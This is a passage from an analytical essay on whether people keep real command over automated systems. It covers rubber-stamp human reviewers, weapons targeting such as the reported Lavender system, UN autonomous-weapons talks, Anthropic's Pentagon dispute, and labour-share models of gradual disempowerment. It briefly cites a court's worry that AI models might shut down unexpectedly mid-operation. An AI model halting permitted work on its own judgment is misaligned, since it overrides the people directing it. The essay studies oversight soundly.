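The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but one round of testing would not be enough. Reviewers who do well in a three-week trial, when they know they are being studied, may do much worse after a year of routine work. Agencies would also write their own justifications, and a council with forty items on its agenda might approve a technical report as carelessly as a clerk approves a refusal. The proposal would work best if an outside body ran the tests and repeated them while the system was in use.

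### The person who takes the blame

A nominal overseer can still be useful to an organisation when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her 2019 paper examined the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation had helped to cause those mistakes.

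The case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits this description well. Accident investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. The company had also disabled the car's emergency braking for times when the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

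The driver was at fault. Elish's argument is about whether a person's share of the blame matches her share of the control, so it doesn't depend on the driver being innocent. The driver could have looked up from her phone, but only the company could have put a second person in the car, kept the emergency braking on or monitored where its drivers were looking.

Laws on human oversight can add to this problem, because they require organisations to attach a person's name to each decision. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats. If a controller misses an alarm, it suggests, investigators should ask why the system produced more alarms than anyone could manage. Legislators could go further and make organisations liable for every error that their reviewers had no fair chance to catch. Organisations would then gain nothing from appointing a reviewer with only formal authority.

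### Reasons to want a human decision that have nothing to do with accuracy

Much of this criticism assumes that the reviewer is there to correct mistakes. Defenders of human decision-making reply that this is only one reason to have a reviewer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), distinguish nine roles a person may play. Besides correcting errors, people may make a decision legitimate by giving reasons for it, protect the dignity of those it affects, or answer for the result. The three law professors want legislators to specify the intended role, because each role requires different conditions.

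A man who loses his disability payments may feel that such a decision should come from somebody who understands what it is to be unable to pay the rent. He may want to describe circumstances that the form had no box for. If the decision was outrageous, he may want a particular official to explain it to a court or lose their job, and software can't be held accountable in that way. All of this could matter to him even if a machine made fewer mistakes than officials do. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, adds that algorithmic decisions are based on how similar people turned out, whereas individual justice sometimes requires somebody to consider whether this case differs from all of them.

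Aziz Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, doubts that these arguments establish a general right to a human decision. Officials are often opaque, hurried and prejudiced too, and a form letter from one shows little respect for the person who receives it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. Huq is right that a human decision isn't automatically respectful, but this is a reason to ask more of officials, and it doesn't address a person's wish to be heard by someone.

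The defenders' argument rules out a nominal reviewer more firmly than the argument from accuracy does. An official who can't change the result can't give anybody a hearing, and one who hasn't read the file can't give reasons for the decision or fairly answer for it. Dignity and accountability are therefore reasons to put people where they have time to listen, most obviously at the appeal stage. In the lender's case, they are reasons to review 300 cases for half an hour each rather than click through 3,000.

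People who are ill, badly informed or afraid of officials are less likely to appeal, so an agency that relied on appeals alone would leave many of its worst mistakes in place. An appeal can also get a wrongly refused claimant their money later, but it comes too late for actions that can't be reversed, such as a missile strike.

### Meaningful human control of weapons

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013, after the British government had said that its weapons would always remain under human control. The group wanted the government to explain what kind of control it meant, and used the word "meaningful" to rule out purely nominal control. The phrase spread quickly, in part because governments could support it without agreeing on what it required.

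In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how the military may acquire such weapons. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

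This is a very weak test of an individual's authority. But the directive also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This review resembles Green's proposal, except that the department reviews itself, the public has no say, and officials can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

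### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published an investigation of how the Israeli military chose targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One of them said he had "zero added-value as a human". According to the report, the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten.

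The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because they haven't seen the records. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a military can require independent examination and have officers who don't follow the rule. If the officers' account is accurate, the people approving targets had formal authority but not effective authority. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the system had wrongly marked one in ten, that would be 3,700 people, and checking that a target is male would not reveal which men were marked by mistake.

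Like the lender's clerk, an officer with 20 seconds to approve each target could help to keep a targeting system outside rules on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts described such a weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL:Talk!, 2026) stresses how much depends on the word "capable". A system that could strike without approval would presumably count even if an officer approved each strike, but one that only produced a list for officers to confirm would probably not, however quickly they confirmed it.

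Speed makes this more pressing. According to IANS, the *Washington Post* has reported that American forces picked out almost 1,000 targets with the help of an Anthropic chatbot within a day of going to war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many officers may have worked in parallel, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone considered each target. But to review every target carefully at that pace, a military would need enough staff for almost 1,000 reviews a day.

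### What the UN talks removed

The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their drafts contained several requirements that would have tested whether a commander's authority was effective. In a working paper on the August 2026 draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) singled out specific measures on how to exercise human judgement, and requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander needs something like these to know what a weapon will do and, afterwards, why it did it.

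Negotiators removed most of them on the final day. IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text and removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a provision that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch says that traceability and explainability were also removed. The report that the group adopted on 4 September still says that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

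At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, states did not agree to begin negotiating a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. By a campaign group's count, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the wording changed overnight. After Russia objected, "negotiate" became "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed.

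Russia maintains that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. These laws do oblige commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters whatever weapon they use, but commanders can only do so with a weapon whose behaviour they can anticipate. The diplomats kept "human control and judgement" in the text but deleted predictability and prior review, which removed much of what an inspector could have checked.

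### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic let American national security agencies use Claude but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from a court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In March Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

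Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court was likely to rehear the case.

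Neither ruling settles how much human judgement a weapon needs. The dispute is about who may set the limit, and both sides can claim to be defending human control. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation. If that happened, a supplier's restriction would override a commander's decision.

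One advantage of a contractual ban over a reviewer is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But it has the same gap as Article 22, because nothing in the wording obviously forbids officers from approving targets that Claude suggests, whether they spend an hour or 20 seconds on the decision. If the Pentagon gets its "any lawful use" term, the limits on autonomy will be the law and the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite.

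### Putting the rules to the benefits office

An inspector can see the differences between these legal designs more clearly by applying them to one workplace. The caseworker who confirmed 80 benefit recommendations a day had time to read 22 files properly and gave the other 58 about a minute each.

| Legal design | What the office would have to show | Would the office pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | A person takes part in every decision | Yes |
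| Article 22 under the 2018 guidance | The caseworker has real influence on the result | Doubtful for the 58 files |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Staff can understand, override and stop the system, and have training, authority and support | Probably, unless "support" includes time |
| The EDPS's presumption of automation | Caseworkers don't depend heavily on the recommendations | No |
| Green's proof before use | Caseworkers catch the system's errors | No |

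Read literally, Article 22 requires only that a person be present. The AI Act improves on this by requiring that the overseer have the means to intervene, which would have exposed the Polish managers who forbade overrides. Under the guidance on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, influence on the outcome matters, but it is usually examined only after somebody has complained, and most people who are refused never learn how the decision was made. Only Green's proposal would require an organisation to measure whether people stop errors.

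Regulators could require that measurement using existing technology. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them, as the EDPS describes. A benefits office could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, provided that it withdrew them before any letter went out. If ten caseworkers each received five in a month and together caught 15 of the 50, an inspector could estimate their catch rate at about 30 per cent, give or take 13 points, which is precise enough to distinguish effective review from routine approval.

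The inspector should also check what happened to caseworkers who overruled the system, and whether claimants who asked for a hearing got one from somebody who could change the result. If the office failed the inspection, the regulator could order it to cut the number of files. Or the regulator could make the office stop describing the decisions as made by caseworkers and give every claimant the rights that come with an automated decision.

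## If human work is not needed, do ownership and votes keep people in command?

Rules on human oversight help only in workplaces that still employ people. If machines did nearly all productive work, people would have to exercise authority mainly as owners and voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of authority to weaken once institutions stop depending on human labour. Simple arithmetic can test the economic part of that claim. The closest evidence on the political part comes from states funded by oil revenue and from shareholders who try to control managers.

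### A labour share of 3 per cent, or of 97

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning capital. Suppose one unit of machine labour can replace one unit of human labour in any job, so employers pay the same for either. If people supply L units and machines supply M, people earn L/(L + M) of the total paid for human and machine labour.

Suppose human and machine labour both start at 100 units, and machine labour doubles every year while human labour stays the same. The human share of the total falls from 50 per cent to 33, 20, 11, 6 and then 3 per cent in the fifth year, when machines supply 3,200 units. This can happen without anyone taking a pay cut. If a unit of labour earns £1 throughout, people still earn £100 while the income of the machines' owners rises from £100 to £3,200.

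Pay per unit of labour might fall, though, because people and machines both need buildings, land and energy. If the supply of these grows as fast as total labour, pay stays the same. If it doesn't grow at all, pay falls by about two thirds, under a standard formula in which human and machine labour together always earn 60 per cent of income. The same fall in people's share of income can therefore occur with steady wages or with much lower ones.

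Now suppose that every product also needs some human work that no machine can do. A simple formula for this is output = 2/(1/L + 1/M), where L is human labour and M is machine labour. With 100 units of each, output is 100. In the fifth year, with 3,200 units of machine labour, output is only 194, and adding more machines can never raise it above 200. Human work is now the scarce input, so people receive 97 per cent of the income if buyers pay for each input according to what its last unit adds.

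The machines multiply equally fast in both examples. The only difference is whether people do something that production needs and machines can't supply. Axios described the need for humans as either a bottleneck that slows the gains from AI or a force multiplier that keeps everyone employed, but in the second example it is both.

### What the economic models assume and find

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds capital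 for them to use.

Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the version with a maximum. The chart therefore illustrates an assumption and is not separate evidence for it. A maximum seems likely eventually, because human brains are finite, but that doesn't tell us when it would be reached.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing can replicate any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature may be supplementary, since an economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of novels. Restrepo proves that, under these assumptions, the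 economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people.

From then on, nobody's work is worth more than the computing it would take to replace it. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing that could otherwise produce £30 of goods, no hospital will pay the nurse more than £30 for that hour. Because this ceiling on wages stays fixed while the economy grows, the share of income that goes to workers tends towards zero.

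Yet total wages stay at or above their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before. In an efficient economy the move can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it. The proof weakens if they need land or energy that the AI economy also uses. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, whereas Duvenaud fears that a family could lose its land to a more productive machine. The proof also covers only workers as a group. When machines take over the last task that needed a particular skill, the pay of people with that skill can drop suddenly.

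Restrepo's figures suggest that this world may be some way off. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people, and only then would the economy reach the starting point of the example with 100 units each. But machines could get there much sooner, because the estimate for computers comes from a 2023 source and a program may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

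*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares three scenarios that run only to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of today's cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), does 90 per cent of that half without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
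|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the average wage rises while the labour share falls by a quarter. Output is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn roughly what they would have earned without it, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. The model leaves out politics. It also leaves out robots, which could take over some of the highly paid physical work in the last column. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and Restrepo sits on the company's economic advisory council.

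### Direction without wages, and wages without direction

People may keep paying for some work because they want a human to do it. Restrepo doubts that this will protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would deny a sick child help from a far better machine because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for chess, where spectators still follow human players even though machines play better. A law can also make human work necessary, for example by requiring a human judge to hear every criminal case.

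Restrepo lists decision-making among the likely bottlenecks, along with policing and national security, so in his model machines end up doing it. Machines may well take over the skill of directing other machines. But people also direct a machine by telling it what they want, and, as with the meal-kit company, an agent can't look up a trade-off that its owners have never made. The economy can grow without the owners making that trade-off if they let the agent choose. So people must direct machines to keep their authority, but growth may not depend on human direction, which would raise wages only if it did.

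It might not employ many people either. If the automated box company's five directors hired fifty auditors and met every day, they would have far more control over the company, but the combined pay of the directors and auditors would barely affect the labour share of a large automated economy.

People could also lose command while their work is still well paid. In the extreme scenario, builders and electricians earn a third more than they would without AI, but an AI system might design the building, order the parts and tell them where to drill. So labour's share of income doesn't prove whether people have kept command.

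If people lose their work, they clearly lose the power to withhold it. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

### What employment data show so far

Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for over a century. That is roughly right, although Korinek and colleagues estimate that it fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, with nearly all of the decline coming before today's AI. They find that AI has had only muted effects on the labour market as a whole. The effects may stay small, or a much larger change may have just begun. We can't yet tell which from current figures, because the three scenarios hardly diverge before 2027.

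Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reports that American finance, information and business services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has grown. AI is one cause, but companies in these sectors also hired too many people during the pandemic.

Junior staff at Anthropic are a more direct case. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the company's report, juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff after early 2025. The company tripled in size over the same period. If its technical teams grew at the same rate, a team of 100 with 21 juniors became a team of 300 with 42, so the number of juniors doubled although their share fell.

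The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports an interview in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains this shift by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". He says that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run experiments and can now use Claude. This is evidence that machines are replacing people who carry out instructions, while the people who give instructions become more valuable. Losing junior roles may still threaten human direction later, because senior engineers develop their intuition as juniors.

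Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global call-centre employment in October 2026 at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight showed a year-on-year fall, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs stalled or declined after the launch of ChatGPT while other office work kept growing, which makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. Of the call-centre workers in those countries who moved to other jobs, about a tenth reached better-paid technical or customer roles, while half went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

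But the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may help by making language easier to trade, so companies can hire across borders more easily. If so, AI can remove a job in one country and create one in another.

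None of this yet amounts to an economy without human direction. A 5 per cent fall in call-centre jobs is a serious loss of income for the people affected, but most of them followed scripts others had written, and managers still decide what the chatbots may offer. Anthropic's agents also spend much of their time waiting for human instructions. Job figures show who does the work, but researchers would need records of who set budgets, chose products and changed goals to show that direction had passed to machines.

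### Owners and the managers they hire

Owners already delegate most decisions, so the history of companies offers some evidence on how well owners keep control. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that America's largest companies had so many small shareholders that managers had come to control many of these companies. For example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that oil companies paid their chief executives more when the world oil price rose, although no executive had caused the rise. Across a wider group of companies, executives received less of this pay for luck if a large shareholder sat on the board.

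Shareholders sometimes overrule managers. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three of the company's twelve board seats against management's wishes. It succeeded because some of the world's largest fund managers voted with it. Millions of savers had money with those firms, but few had any say in the vote. At Meta, the other shareholders could not have won such a vote, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes with a small minority of the shares.

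Control of a company can depend heavily on its workers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. The board had the formal authority, but the company was worth little without its staff. If AI agents had been doing the research, the board might well have prevailed. Automation can therefore strengthen owners and directors at the expense of workers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that it would weaken owners.

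An AI manager might also be easier to supervise than a human one. Owners could test it on thousands of hypothetical decisions before appointing it, and have a second system read every contract it signs. But they would then depend on the second system's summary, much as the box company's directors depended on the first. The record of human managers suggests that ownership gives people command when somebody with a large enough stake pays attention and can replace the manager. Small savers whose money passes through a pension fund and an asset manager rarely meet that condition now.

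Ownership is also very unequal. The richest 10% of American households own close to 90% of household-owned shares. If human work were not needed and nothing else changed, most people would have to rely on their votes.

### States that live on oil

An oil state can draw much of its revenue from an industry that employs few people, as could a state that taxed AI profits instead of its citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. He suggested that oil revenue let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and spend more on repression.

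Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its oil income rose. Many oil states were authoritarian before anyone found oil there. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only around the late 1970s, after governments had taken over their oil industries and started keeping profits that used to go to foreign companies. On that reading, the danger comes when rulers control a large income that doesn't depend on their people.

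The exceptions suggest that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. Norway's parliament was a century and a half old when oil companies found the country's first major field in 1969. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 per cent a year. Botswana, which depends on diamonds, has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed throughout.

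Kuwait shows that people can lose their say in government while keeping their income. Its citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They elected a parliament that could question ministers, until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Earlier emirs had suspended it in 1976 and 1986.

Even the successful cases don't test a state that has no use for its people. Most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, and Botswana's police and soldiers are human. Oil production itself needs workers. In late 1978 a strike by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's export income, and he fled the country in January. Nobody could organise that strike at an automated oil field or a data centre run by AI systems, so the oil states probably make the future look safer than it is. They may also exaggerate the danger in one way, because a ruler can seize an oil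 field more easily than the profits of many AI companies in several countries.

So votes can keep a government with an independent source of income answerable if citizens already have courts, parties and a free press to defend their votes. Democracies therefore have a reason to settle how they will control and share AI income before they depend on it. They may not have long, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree.

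### Whether a company can afford to wait for people

Even if owners and voters want people to stay in charge, competition may make it too expensive. Paying a few directors costs a highly automated company little, but the delays while machines wait for their decisions may cost it a lot, especially in AI development, where companies are racing one another.

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No safety incident had forced the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

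The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The case shows that a leading company can withstand a short pause in one part of its work, but it is weak evidence that a company could withstand keeping people in charge of everything.

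Waiting periods before a company uses a new model to develop the next one would have more effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates of delay all come from one model with wide uncertainty. For the extra time to help, people would have to use it to examine the new system.

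Amodei argues that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may be true now, but it depends on AI companies competing for human staff. As agents take over more of the research, recruits will have less influence.

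Others want companies to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same dilemma the ten box companies faced, in which nobody wants to slow down alone. It quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." According to The Next Web, on the day of Amodei's announcement OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

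Such an agreement would remove most of the penalty for waiting, but only if everyone could check that the others were complying. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Foreign rivals are another difficulty. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China, while Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American rules would slow Chinese companies too, partly because the American models they draw on would be less capable. Chinese companies would still slow down less than American ones.

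Most companies are not in such a race. A water company with a local monopoly can wait a week for its directors to approve a new reservoir, but the box company's customers would not wait for its directors to decide.

### Protecting people's influence

One proposal is to spread ownership of capital. Bot Mutiny reports that Wilmers and colleagues recommend that technology companies give their workers shares. This would help people who already have jobs at successful companies, but not the junior workers those companies never hire or the people leaving call centres. Restrepo mentions the broader option of treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns to everyone.

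The amounts would be large but not absurd. In the extreme scenario for 2030, labour's share of income falls by about 15 percentage points and capital's share rises to 55 per cent. To make up for the whole fall, households that live on wages would need about 27 per cent of all capital income, on top of any they already receive.

The form of ownership matters as much as the amount. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded state investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. People who hold shares in their own names are better protected against such a cut, although they may sell them in a bad year. Norway's state fund, by contrast, owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and votes them as a single large shareholder, so it can put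 pressure on managers that scattered savers can't.

Taxes on capital could raise enough money to compensate workers without changing who owns the capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that fully compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of national income, or about 16 per cent of capital income if the tax didn't lead owners to invest less or move abroad. They warn that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. Transfers also give people money but no control over the machines, and a government can keep paying people after it has stopped listening to them, as in Kuwait.

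Legislators could instead reserve certain decisions for humans. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work helps to estimate how much growth this would sacrifice. He thinks judicial work may be supplementary, so a country could keep human judges without slowing its growth much. Requiring a person to approve every delivery would recreate the formula in which output can never pass 200. The hardest choices concern policing and national security, which Restrepo counts as likely bottlenecks and where people have the most to fear from losing control. A sensible law would, for example, leave routine police scheduling to machines but let only humans decide whether to use force against a crowd, suspend an election or change what the machines may do.

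To discourage officials from merely signing what a system recommends, an inspector could plant test cases here too, and the law could give officials independent advisers and enough time. The law would also need to stop machines from carrying out orders that bypass the official, since there might be no soldiers left to refuse them.

Governments would also need to notice when people are losing influence. The labour share can warn of changes in incomes and bargaining power, but it doesn't measure command. The share of output that households buy, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 70 per cent in the United States, comes closer because it shows how much production still depends on what people want. Statisticians could also track the proportion of company shares whose owners choose how to vote them, and auditors could record how often boards change an AI system's plan and whether the system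 then carries out the change.

A warning is useful only if people can still act on it. A parliament could therefore decide now that, for example, each percentage point lost from labour's share of national income will automatically move a fixed amount of company stock into accounts owned by citizens, who would vote the shares themselves. A later parliament could repeal the rule unless the constitution protected it. But the transfers would begin while employers still needed workers, and citizens would not have to win approval for them again after losing the power to strike.
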